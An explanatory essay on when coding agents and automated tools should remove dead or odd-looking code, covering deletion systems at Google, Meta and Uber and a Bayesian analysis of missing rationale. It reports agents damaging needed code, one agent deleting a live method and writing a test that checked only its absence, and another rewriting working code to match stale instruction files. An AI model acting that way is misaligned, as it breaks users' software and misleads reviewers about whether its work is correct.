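Sensenmann submits more than 1,000 deletions a week and has removed nearly 5% of Google's C++ code. Norman does not give the share of deletions that engineers reject, but describes some exceptions. Some programs exist only to show other programmers how to use a library, and others run in places where Google cannot record their use. Engineers can put such code on a list that exempts it from deletion by Sensenmann.

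Meta's system, SCARF, can work on individual functions and variables. Meta's *Automating dead code cleanup* (2023) describes how it combines a map of references in the code with records of what runs in production to find code that nothing live can reach. SCARF also searches for each candidate's name as plain text, in case a program calls it in a way the map does not show. This search leaves some dead code in place, but Meta considers a wrong deletion the more serious error.

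SCARF deleted more than 100 million lines of code over five years, in over 370,000 change requests. The abstract of *Dead Code Removal at Meta* (2023) instead gives 104 million lines "in the last year alone". The five-year period is probably correct, because Meta's *Automating product deprecation* (2023) gives one year for deleted data and five for deleted code.

When Meta's engineers caught a wrong proposal to delete code, the code was typically in use through an indirect route that SCARF could not yet detect. For example, a program may choose a function by looking up its name in a list while it runs. Some wrong deletions got past the reviewers and reached production. Meta does not report how many, but for some programming languages it trusts the analysis enough to let SCARF delete code without human approval.

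Uber's Piranha helps remove code left behind by feature flags, switches that let a company turn part of an app on or off for chosen users. Once a flag has the same setting for everybody, the code for the other setting doesn't normally run. According to SiliconANGLE (2020), Piranha looks for flags that nobody has changed for a set period, such as eight weeks, checks whether they are in active use, and sends the proposed deletion to a developer. Uber's engineers called deciding whether to delete a flag "surprisingly nontrivial". A team might, for instance, keep an apparently finished flag as an emergency off switch. Uber's *Introducing Piranha* also warns that code behind an obsolete flag can still run if the system that controls the flags makes an error.

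InfoQ (2020) reports that developers processed almost 95% of Piranha's proposals for Objective-C, 75% for Swift and about 55% for Java. They did not necessarily reject the rest. Java proposals needed more manual work, and iPhone app developers, who use Objective-C and Swift, had an extra incentive to make their apps smaller. Between 71.46% (Java) and 99.41% (Objective-C) of proposals passed the automatic tests. A failed test may mean only that Piranha edited the code badly, so these figures do not show how often the code was needed.

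The companies' experience still suggests that mistakes are uncommon. If 5% of Sensenmann's deletions were harmful, Google's engineers would deal with about 50 harmful ones every week. They might not tolerate this for long, especially since Norman says their feedback is already more often negative than positive. Google nevertheless estimates that the system has saved tens of times what it cost. The true rate is therefore probably below 5%, and perhaps far below.

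### Agents that clean up without a history

An agent working in an ordinary repository usually has no record of what runs in production. In *RepoClean*, Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested how well agents could identify obsolete code without one. They took code that developers had deleted from 34 Python projects and put it back into the current versions. They kept only cases where this made at least one test file fail, removed the projects' history, and asked agents to clean up. The 200 tasks required deleting an average of 257 lines across nearly 16 files.

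One of the projects was Jedi, a tool that suggests code to programmers as they type. When its developers stopped supporting Python 2, they deleted a function that converted data for that version of the language. The function had once been needed, and an agent could have worked out that it no longer was by checking which versions the project still supported.

GPT-6 Astra, the most successful of the seven models, completed 23% of the tasks and deleted, on average, 76% of the lines it should have. Three other models deleted a smaller share of the obsolete lines, by 28 to 37 percentage points, when they were given a general request to repair the software instead of an explicit instruction to clean up.

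The agents also damaged code that was needed. In 113 of the tasks, some test files still passed at the start, so the researchers could check for new failures. Across all seven models, 115 of the 791 attempts at these tasks (15%) caused at least one of those files to fail. In 72 of those 115 attempts, the agent had also repaired something.

In one case, Kimi K3 deleted a method that the current program still used, then wrote a test that checked only that the method was gone, not whether deleting it was right. That test passed, but one of the project's own tests began to fail because it called the missing method.

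The 15% is a rate per attempt, not the chance that any one strange structure is needed. Each attempt could involve hundreds of deletions, and some agents also added code, so a single deletion probably caused harm less often. However, the tests could detect failures only in the behaviour they covered. The reinserted code was also unusual because it was known to be obsolete and broke something, two clues that an agent lacks when it finds an odd line in a working program.

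### From unused code to an odd line

The deletion programmes select code that nothing appears to use, whereas an odd line in a busy function may run thousands of times a day. Deleting the apparently unused code caused almost no harm, but that is very little evidence that deleting the odd line would be safe. A line that runs can be useless only if its effect no longer matters, and usage logs don't record whether it does.

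Some odd lines allow a more definite test of whether they are needed. In Meta's example, a branch handles objects of a type called `PhotoRenderer`. If no part of the program creates such an object, the branch can never run and SCARF can safely remove it. An agent can sometimes show that a special case can never run by checking everything that could trigger it, including other programs and stored data.

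It is riskier to assume that a special case is useless because it has not run recently. Many safeguards exist for rare events, as Cloudflare's processor limit did, so a year without use is to be expected whether a safeguard is useful or not. Google can reasonably treat a long-unused program as dead because most programs are meant to be run, but the same rule would work poorly for error handling.

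The starting probabilities below are estimates of how often a structure has a reason that still applies, before the agent considers what its search of the records did or didn't find.

| What the agent knows about the structure | Starting probability of a live reason |
|---|---|
| References, usage logs and a text search all show it to be unused | Below 5% |
| It has no visible callers, but there are no usage logs | 5–25% |
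| It repeats a test whose result is already known a few lines earlier | 15–45% |
| It is odd in some other way, but runs and has an effect | 20–90% |

The second range is mainly a judgement. It has to be higher than the first because Google and Meta both needed usage records to find programs and functions that a map of the code would misclassify, and *RepoClean* shows that agents make such mistakes too. The third range is based on the ten false alarms among Engler and colleagues' 34 redundant checks, with an allowance for sampling error. It assumes that a false alarm marks a check worth keeping, which will not always be true.

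No direct count supports the last range. Its lower end is close to the figure for redundant checks because odd code with a visible effect is presumably needed at least as often as a check with no visible effect. Its upper end is high because strange lines are rarely known bugs, and because programmers are much less likely to add a special case by accident than to leave something out. It is below 100% because code often outlives its purpose, as the checks on `GetFrame` and Jedi's Python 2 function did.

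The type of oddity affects how likely code is to be needed more than the degree of oddity does. A specific addition, such as an exception for one phone model or a delay of exactly 250 milliseconds, is among the most likely to be needed because somebody probably chose it in response to a problem. A wrong-looking name that differs from hundreds of otherwise identical uses is among the least likely, and the agent should consider correcting the name before it considers deleting the code.

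## Weighing missing history against oddity

An agent that has searched the records and found no reason for a strange piece of code should become more willing to delete it, because the search would sometimes have found a good reason if one existed. How much more willing depends on how likely the search was to find such a reason. In most projects, a failed search only modestly lowers the probability that the code has a reason that still applies, so it rarely justifies deleting code whose loss could do serious damage.

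### How much a failed search proves

The calculation is simplest in odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. If a structure has a 50% chance of having a reason that still applies, the odds are 1. If the chance is 20%, the odds are 0.25.

Let r be the chance that the search finds a record if the structure has a live reason, and f the chance that it finds an apparent reason if there is no live one. The search then comes back empty with probability 1 − r for a live structure and 1 − f for a dead one. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability after new evidence, gives:

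odds after a failed search = odds before × (1 − r) / (1 − f)

If r and f are equal, the failed search changes nothing. If r is 100%, one failed search proves that the structure is dead.

The essay *absence of evidence is not evidence of absence as a limit* illustrates the formula with confessions. A confession is strong evidence of guilt, but if few guilty people confess, the lack of one is very weak evidence of innocence. Likewise, a commit message that explains what would go wrong without a line of code is strong evidence for keeping it, but such messages are so rare that the lack of one is very weak evidence for removing the line.

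The formula applies only to an agent that has searched for a reason. Eva and Hartmann note that Bayesian theory has no standard way to update on a mere lack of relevant evidence, as when somebody leaves a fan on overnight because they know of no good reason to think it dangerous. A search avoids this problem because it can succeed or fail, and the agent can update on the result. An agent that can't think of a purpose for a line but hasn't searched for one has learned much less.

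### The three parts of r

A search succeeds only if somebody wrote the reason down, the trail leads to that record, and the reader recognises the reason on seeing it. So r is the product of three probabilities:

r = chance that somebody wrote it × chance that the trail arrives × chance that the reader recognises it

Suppose the starting odds are even, f is zero, and the trail and the reader never fail, so only the recording rate, r, matters. In the sample that Sun and colleagues labelled, ten of the 63 commit messages stated the Need, so r is 16% for an agent that reads only messages. A failed search multiplies the odds of a live reason by 0.84, which lowers its probability from 50% to about 46%. For an agent that reads every linked record, r is 34 out of 63, or 54%, and the probability falls to about 32%.

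In a hypothetical set of 100 live structures and 100 dead ones, a search of all the linked records finds reasons for 54 of the live ones and none of the dead ones. Of the 146 structures without a recorded reason, 46 (32%) are live.

| Search that finds nothing | r | Probability of a live reason, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Commit messages only | 16% | 46% |
| All linked records | 54% | 32% |
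| All linked records, with an imperfect trail and reader | 32% | 40% |

The last row is more realistic. It assumes that a patient search of tickets and pull requests finds the right record 65% of the time, the middle of the range estimated earlier, and that the reader recognises 91% of recorded Needs, as Argus did.

Sampling error matters less than these losses. If the true recording rate is between 40% and 65%, the 32% figure could be anywhere from 26% to 38%. Differences between projects also matter more than sampling error. Dhaouadi and colleagues found some rationale in nearly every message about Linux's out-of-memory killer. Their definition of rationale was broader than a Need, but if r were 90% for that code, a failed search would lower the probability from 50% to 9%.

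### Whether authors explain code that looks odd

The example assumes that developers explain odd structures as often as they explain ordinary changes, but they may explain odd structures more often, because an author who knows that a line looks wrong can expect questions about it. Sun and colleagues believe that developers leave constraints and side effects unstated unless these become especially noticeable during implementation or review, and reviewers tend to notice strange workarounds. If authors recorded 80% of the live reasons for odd code, a failed search would lower the probability from 50% to 17%.

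A missing explanation is therefore stronger evidence when the reader had more reason to expect one. *When Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence*, a psychology paper, derives the same principle from Bayesian inference and tests it in two experiments on how people learn from things not happening.

But authors may explain odd code less often than other code. Much odd code exists because of constraints, and Sun and colleagues found no recorded constraints. If authors recorded 20% of the reasons for odd code, a failed search would lower the probability that a reason exists from 50% to only 44%.

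Warning suppressions mark code that developers knew looked odd. Static analysis tools check a program for likely mistakes without running it, and developers who disagree with a warning can add an instruction to hide it. *Quieting the Static* (Liargkovas, Panourgia and Spinellis, 2023) examined two samples of these suppressions in Java projects, 708 in all. The code needed no change in 61% of one sample and 68% of the other, although these figures include tests and automatically generated files. Another 27% to 34% hid problems that the developers had left unfixed, and in only 4% or 5% of cases the tool had analysed the code incorrectly. Deliberately odd code can therefore be either a shortcut or a necessary exception.

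A comment can also admit that code is odd without explaining why. *An Empirical Study of Suppressed Static Analysis Warnings* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a class named `stdout`, which is also the name of something built into Python. The comment beside it names the warning to hide but gives no reason for the choice of class name. Another developer explained that an unconventional function name matched the one used in an outside library, which a reader could not have learned from the name of the warning.

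The 63 commits are also an imperfect guide to r, which concerns only changes that have a live reason. Some of the 29 commits without a Need may have been tidying that had little to explain, and leaving those out would raise r above 54%.

### Combining oddity with missing history

Oddity is evidence about whether a structure has a live reason. Its strength is the ratio of how often structures with a live reason look odd in that way to how often structures without one do. If a delay of exactly 250 milliseconds were three times as common among structures with a live reason, seeing one would raise the probability of a live reason from 50% to 75%. For a name that differs from hundreds of otherwise identical uses, the ratio would be well below 1, which would lower the probability. Nobody has measured these ratios. The starting probabilities suggested earlier for odd code already account for its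 appearance, so an agent that starts from them should not count the oddity again.

To combine the ratio for oddity with the ratio for the failed search, the agent needs the recording rate for code that is odd in the same way, because an author who knows a line looks odd may be more or less likely to explain it. For the delay, multiplying the two ratios gives 3 × 0.46, or 1.38, and a probability of 58%. That probability may be wrong because 0.46 comes from the recording rate for ordinary commits.

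| Share of live reasons recorded for such code | Combined ratio | Probability of a live reason, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.6 | 38% |
| 54% | 1.38 | 58% |
| 20% | 2.4 | 71% |

The same delay and a search that finds no explanation for it could therefore make it either more or less likely that the delay exists for a reason that still applies.

An agent can roughly estimate how often a project's history explains its workarounds. It could pick ten workarounds whose purpose is clear from the code or the tests, then check how many have an explanation in the history. If eight do, failing to find an explanation for an eleventh is meaningful, but if only one does, the agent learns almost nothing from the failed search. Workarounds by the same author are the best comparison.

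### Clues without a written reason

The commit that added a line can contain evidence of why it exists even if the commit message is empty. A test added in the same commit is probably the best clue. The agent can delete the line and run the test. If the test fails, somebody wanted the behaviour that the line produces, and the test's name or data may show why. If the test passes, that proves little, because the test may not check the line's effect.

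It also helps to know that the commit fixed a bug, because most of the program code changed in such commits is part of the fix. The date can also help. A one-line change late on a Sunday, followed within an hour by a new release, was probably a response to an emergency, so the agent can look for tickets, outage reports and other commits from the same weekend.

Later edits are harder to interpret. Haas, Niedermayr and colleagues (2019), in *Is Static Analysis Able to Identify Unnecessary Source Code?*, looked at 418 files that developers had deleted in clean-ups. Of these, 355 (85%) had not changed recently, compared with 66% of files in general. A lack of recent changes is therefore weak evidence that code is dead. If we treat the two percentages as a likelihood ratio, a 50% chance that the code has a live reason would fall to about 44%.

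That result concerns whole files that nobody touched. If developers have repeatedly edited the function around an odd line and kept the line, they may have known its purpose, or they may have been as unsure as the agent and afraid to remove it. An edit that adapts the line to new code is better evidence, because somebody made an effort to keep it working. Even then, the person may only have been renaming a variable throughout the file.

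These clues often come from a single event. A developer who fixes an outage on a Sunday may add a test and put "fix" in the commit message. An agent that treated the test, the date and the word as three independent clues would become far too confident.

### How low the probability must be

Let B be the benefit of removing a dead structure and C the cost of removing a live one, both compared with leaving the code alone. If p is the probability of a live reason, removal gains B with probability 1 − p and loses C with probability p. It is worthwhile on average only if (1 − p)B is greater than pC, which means:

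p < B / (B + C)

Suppose removing a dead structure would save five hours of work over the coming years, while removing a live one would add a hundred. Removal is then worthwhile only if the probability that the structure is live is below 5/105, or about 4.8%. If the odds start even and f is zero, a failed search brings the probability below that threshold only if r is more than 95%. Reading all the linked records gave an r of 54%, even with a perfect trail and a perfect reader.

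| Starting probability of a live reason | r needed to justify removal | Probability after a failed search with r at 54% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 2.4% |
| 10% | 55% | 4.9% |
| 20% | 80% | 10% |
| 50% | 95% | 32% |
| 90% | 99.4% | 81% |

With these costs, a failed search can change the decision only for a structure that was probably dead to begin with, so the starting probability deserves at least as much care as the search. Haas and colleagues ran UCDetector, a tool that looks for classes nothing refers to, on code from several projects. Developers said they still needed 52 of the 76 classes it reported as dead (68%), mostly because the program loaded them by name while running. The researchers also investigated by hand and found 44 classes that the program could not reach, none of which the developers needed. The starting range of 5% to 25% suggested earlier for code without visible callers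 therefore applies only after someone has checked for such indirect uses.

The threshold also depends on B, which is easy to underestimate because the harm from dead code is spread over years. Uber says that developers have to work out what old feature-flag code does and keep testing it, and that the code slows down every build. Norman adds that people making large-scale changes at Google may convert dead code because they don't know it never runs.

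Dead code can also start to do harm. Hu and colleagues found six suppressions that had stopped hiding any warnings and later began to hide new ones. In one case, a developer changed a class's superclass, which produced a new warning, and an old suppression comment that had been doing nothing hid it.

C varies even more than B. If deleting the code would only misplace a blank line in a log file, C may be smaller than B, and the agent can delete the code on fairly weak evidence. If the code is a check that protects customers' money, C may be thousands of times larger. The people who would bear C are often not those who would enjoy B, so an agent shouldn't set these values by considering only the programmer who asked for a tidier file.

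### What an answer from the owner is worth

An agent that can't get below the threshold by searching may be able to ask whoever is responsible for the code. If the owner's answer is always right, its value is the smaller of two amounts:

value of asking = min((1 − p)B, pC)

If an agent would otherwise keep the code, the answer helps only if the code is dead, so it is worth (1 − p)B on average. If the agent would otherwise delete the code, the answer helps only if the code is live, so it is worth pC on average. Without asking, the agent would always make the choice with the smaller of these two values.

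After a failed search of all the linked records, p is 32%, and a reliable answer is worth about 3.4 hours. If getting an answer takes 15 minutes in total, counting everyone's time, asking is worthwhile whenever p is between 0.25% and 95%. An answer is worth the most at the removal threshold, where the agent is least sure whether to remove the code.

The owner's reliability matters a great deal. Suppose the owner recognises all dead code but also wrongly dismisses one live structure in ten. From even odds, the answer "we don't need it" would leave a 9% chance of a live reason, still too high for deletion. After the failed search, the same answer would lower that chance to 4.4%, just under the threshold. But the answer would then be worth only about 16 minutes, because the time saved by deleting dead code would barely exceed the time lost to mistakes. Debian got this kind of wrong answer from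 OpenSSL about a live line.

Sometimes nobody knows whether code is still needed. Haas and colleagues asked developers about 50 groups of apparently unnecessary files. One team found code so old that nobody understood it well enough to be sure. Two developers of Jenkins, a program for automating software builds, would not delete anything on the list. Jenkins has thousands of plug-ins written by other people, so even its core developers could not tell which code outsiders relied on.

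### Switching the code off first

When nobody can answer, the agent may be able to disable the structure, wait for complaints and restore it if necessary, which system administrators call a scream test. In Microsoft's *Moving from a ‘Scream Test’ to holistic lifecycle management*, an engineer recalls that the company began shutting down particular servers to see who noticed. It expected to find only a few unused machines, but about 15% were unused. *Scream Test*, a set of notes on the method, advises looking for the system's owner and purpose first, and requires a quick and simple way to restore it. It also suggests switching the system off for about an hour, turning it back on and then waiting for reports of trouble.

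A trial lowers the cost of a mistake, provided that the mistake shows up in time. Let d be the chance that removing a live structure causes visible trouble during the trial, and c the cost of that trouble before somebody restores the code. If the agent deletes the structure permanently after a quiet trial, the threshold becomes:

p < B / (B + dc + (1 − d)C)

The table uses the same values of B and C as before, and an assumed five hours for trouble during the trial. It leaves out the work of setting up the trial.

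| Chance that a trial reveals the harm | Highest probability at which trial and removal are worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 0% | 4.8% |
| 50% | 8.7% |
| 90% | 26% |
| 99% | 46% |

If a structure still has a 32% chance of serving a current purpose after the search, it would need a trial that reveals about 94% of the possible harm. That is realistic for a button that customers press all day, but not for a safeguard against rare events, such as Cloudflare's processor limit. If the danger arises once a year on average, a two-week trial has about a 4% chance of including it, which hardly changes the threshold. The trial would have to run for about three years to have a 95% chance.

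An agent can sometimes trigger the rare event deliberately, for instance by disabling a limit on a test machine and sending it the kind of input the limit is meant to stop. This is usually better than waiting, because it raises d without putting real users at risk.

Some harm also goes unnoticed or can't be undone. Debian's weak keys went undetected for two years, and restoring the missing line did not fix the keys already generated. Git can restore deleted code, but it can't recover lost data or make leaked secrets secret again. For such harm, c is as large as C, so a trial has no advantage.

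### When the reason is lost for good

Taken literally, Chesterton's rule permanently protects any structure whose reason nobody can recover. *Never tear down a fence until you know why it was erected* gives the example of an old woman who painted a road pink because she liked the colour, then died without telling anyone. Nobody will ever learn her reason, but it would be absurd to keep the road pink forever. The article accepts that we can't judge a reason we don't know, but argues that this doesn't mean we should leave the fence standing.

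*Chesterton’s Fence and paralysing your organization* (2025) describes a service at the writer's former workplace that went through a central database at three every morning and flagged users one to seven, except four. It was left over from an experiment related to data-protection law. Everyone agreed that the flag was probably useless, but the company sent it to its other applications along with the rest of its employee data, so nobody could rule out that one of them relied on it.

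The article argues that teams build around such things. When the company needs another flag, developers add a new field beside the old one, and later programmers have to guess which field works. After ten years of this, simple changes can take six months.

Defenders of the rule usually reply, as Farnam Street does, that it only requires people to understand something before they change it. That doesn't help with the pink road, because nobody will ever understand why it is pink.

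A better reply is that a programmer can often learn what a structure does now even if the original reason for it is lost. The company could have recorded which applications read the old flag, then withheld it from them one at a time. That would not have revealed why the experiment left out user four, but nobody deciding whether to delete the service still needed to know.

*Things have reasons* goes further and recommends a bias against the status quo for anyone who must have one, since organisations already favour whatever exists. The essay's writer has found that the reasons behind old fences are often disappointing. A fence may have kept out the dog of a neighbour who moved away 15 years ago, or satisfied a rule that the city has since repealed. People who never look for the reason tend to imagine a better one. The writer advises finding the original arguments where possible and weighing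 them like any others.

The removal threshold does much the same for reasons that nobody can find. If the records have disappeared, r is close to zero and a failed search barely changes the probability of a live reason, so the agent compares the starting probability with the threshold. Repainting a road does little harm even if somebody had a reason for the pink, so B and C might be equal, and the agent would keep the pink only if a live reason were more likely than not. The agent would keep a strange check in a payment system because C is large, not because nobody can explain the check.

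This also removes a perverse effect of the literal rule. A programmer can show that a written reason has lapsed but can't refute one that nobody wrote down, so the rule protects unexplained code more than explained code.

### When the recorded reason is false or out of date

The examples so far set f to zero, which assumes that a search never finds an apparent reason for a dead structure. In practice, a search can find a reason that never applied to the structure, or one that once applied but no longer does. These two cases affect the calculation differently.

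Argus supplied a false Need for about a third of the commits that had none on record. If such mistakes are equally common for live and dead structures, they make a failed search less likely by the same proportion in both cases, so a failed search still lowers the probability from 50% to 32%. But they make a successful search much less convincing. Finding an apparent reason multiplies the odds by r/f. With a recording rate of 54% and a false Need for 35% of the rest, r is 70% and f is 35%, so the probability rises from 50% to only 67%.

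Expired reasons make a failed search weaker evidence, because a dead structure that was once useful is as likely to have a record as a live one. If half of all dead structures once had a reason, and developers recorded it at the usual 54%, f is 27%. A failed search then lowers the probability from 50% to 39%, rather than to 32%. If every dead structure once had a reason, r and f are equal, and a failed search provides no evidence.

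Warning suppressions often expire, which is easy to measure by rerunning the analysis tool. Hu and colleagues found that 952 of 1,873 suppressions (50.8%) in ten Python projects no longer hid any warning. The share ranged from 3 of 104 in one project to 136 of 138 in another. In 99 of these 952 cases, the tool's makers had renamed the warning and the projects still used the old name. The projects' developers may well have still wanted to hide those warnings, so the right fix could be to update the comment rather than delete it.

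An agent that finds a recorded reason can estimate the probability of a live reason in two steps. Let q be the chance that the recorded reason is true, applies to this structure and still holds, and let u be the chance of another live reason if it doesn't. Then:

p = q + (1 − q)u

If a ticket is 80% likely to be right about the structure, and its reason has a 50% chance of still holding, q is 40%. With u at 20%, p is 52%. If the agent then proves that the ticket's reason has expired, q drops to zero, but p is still 20%, about four times the example's removal threshold. OkHttp's obsolete code for Android 4.4, for instance, turned out to have a second use.

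Outdated records can also lead an agent to destroy code that works. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) tested two agents on 40 projects in which an `AGENTS.md` file of instructions for agents contradicted the existing code. One agent, Codex CLI, rewrote the code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, removing a median of 198 lines. The projects' original tests failed in 17 of those 20 runs when the researchers restored them. In one project, the agent replaced a list of named values called `Column` with plain text constants, as the file asked, and the tests could no longer load `Column`. The other agent, Claude Code, never rewrote existing code.

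Adding one sentence to make the agents follow the code raised the share of choices that matched the code from about 4% to 91%, and neither agent then rewrote anything. In all 160 of these runs, the agents also reported the conflicts they found. An agent should likewise check the code before relying on a commit message that calls a structure redundant, because the message may be false, as the one in poethepoet was.
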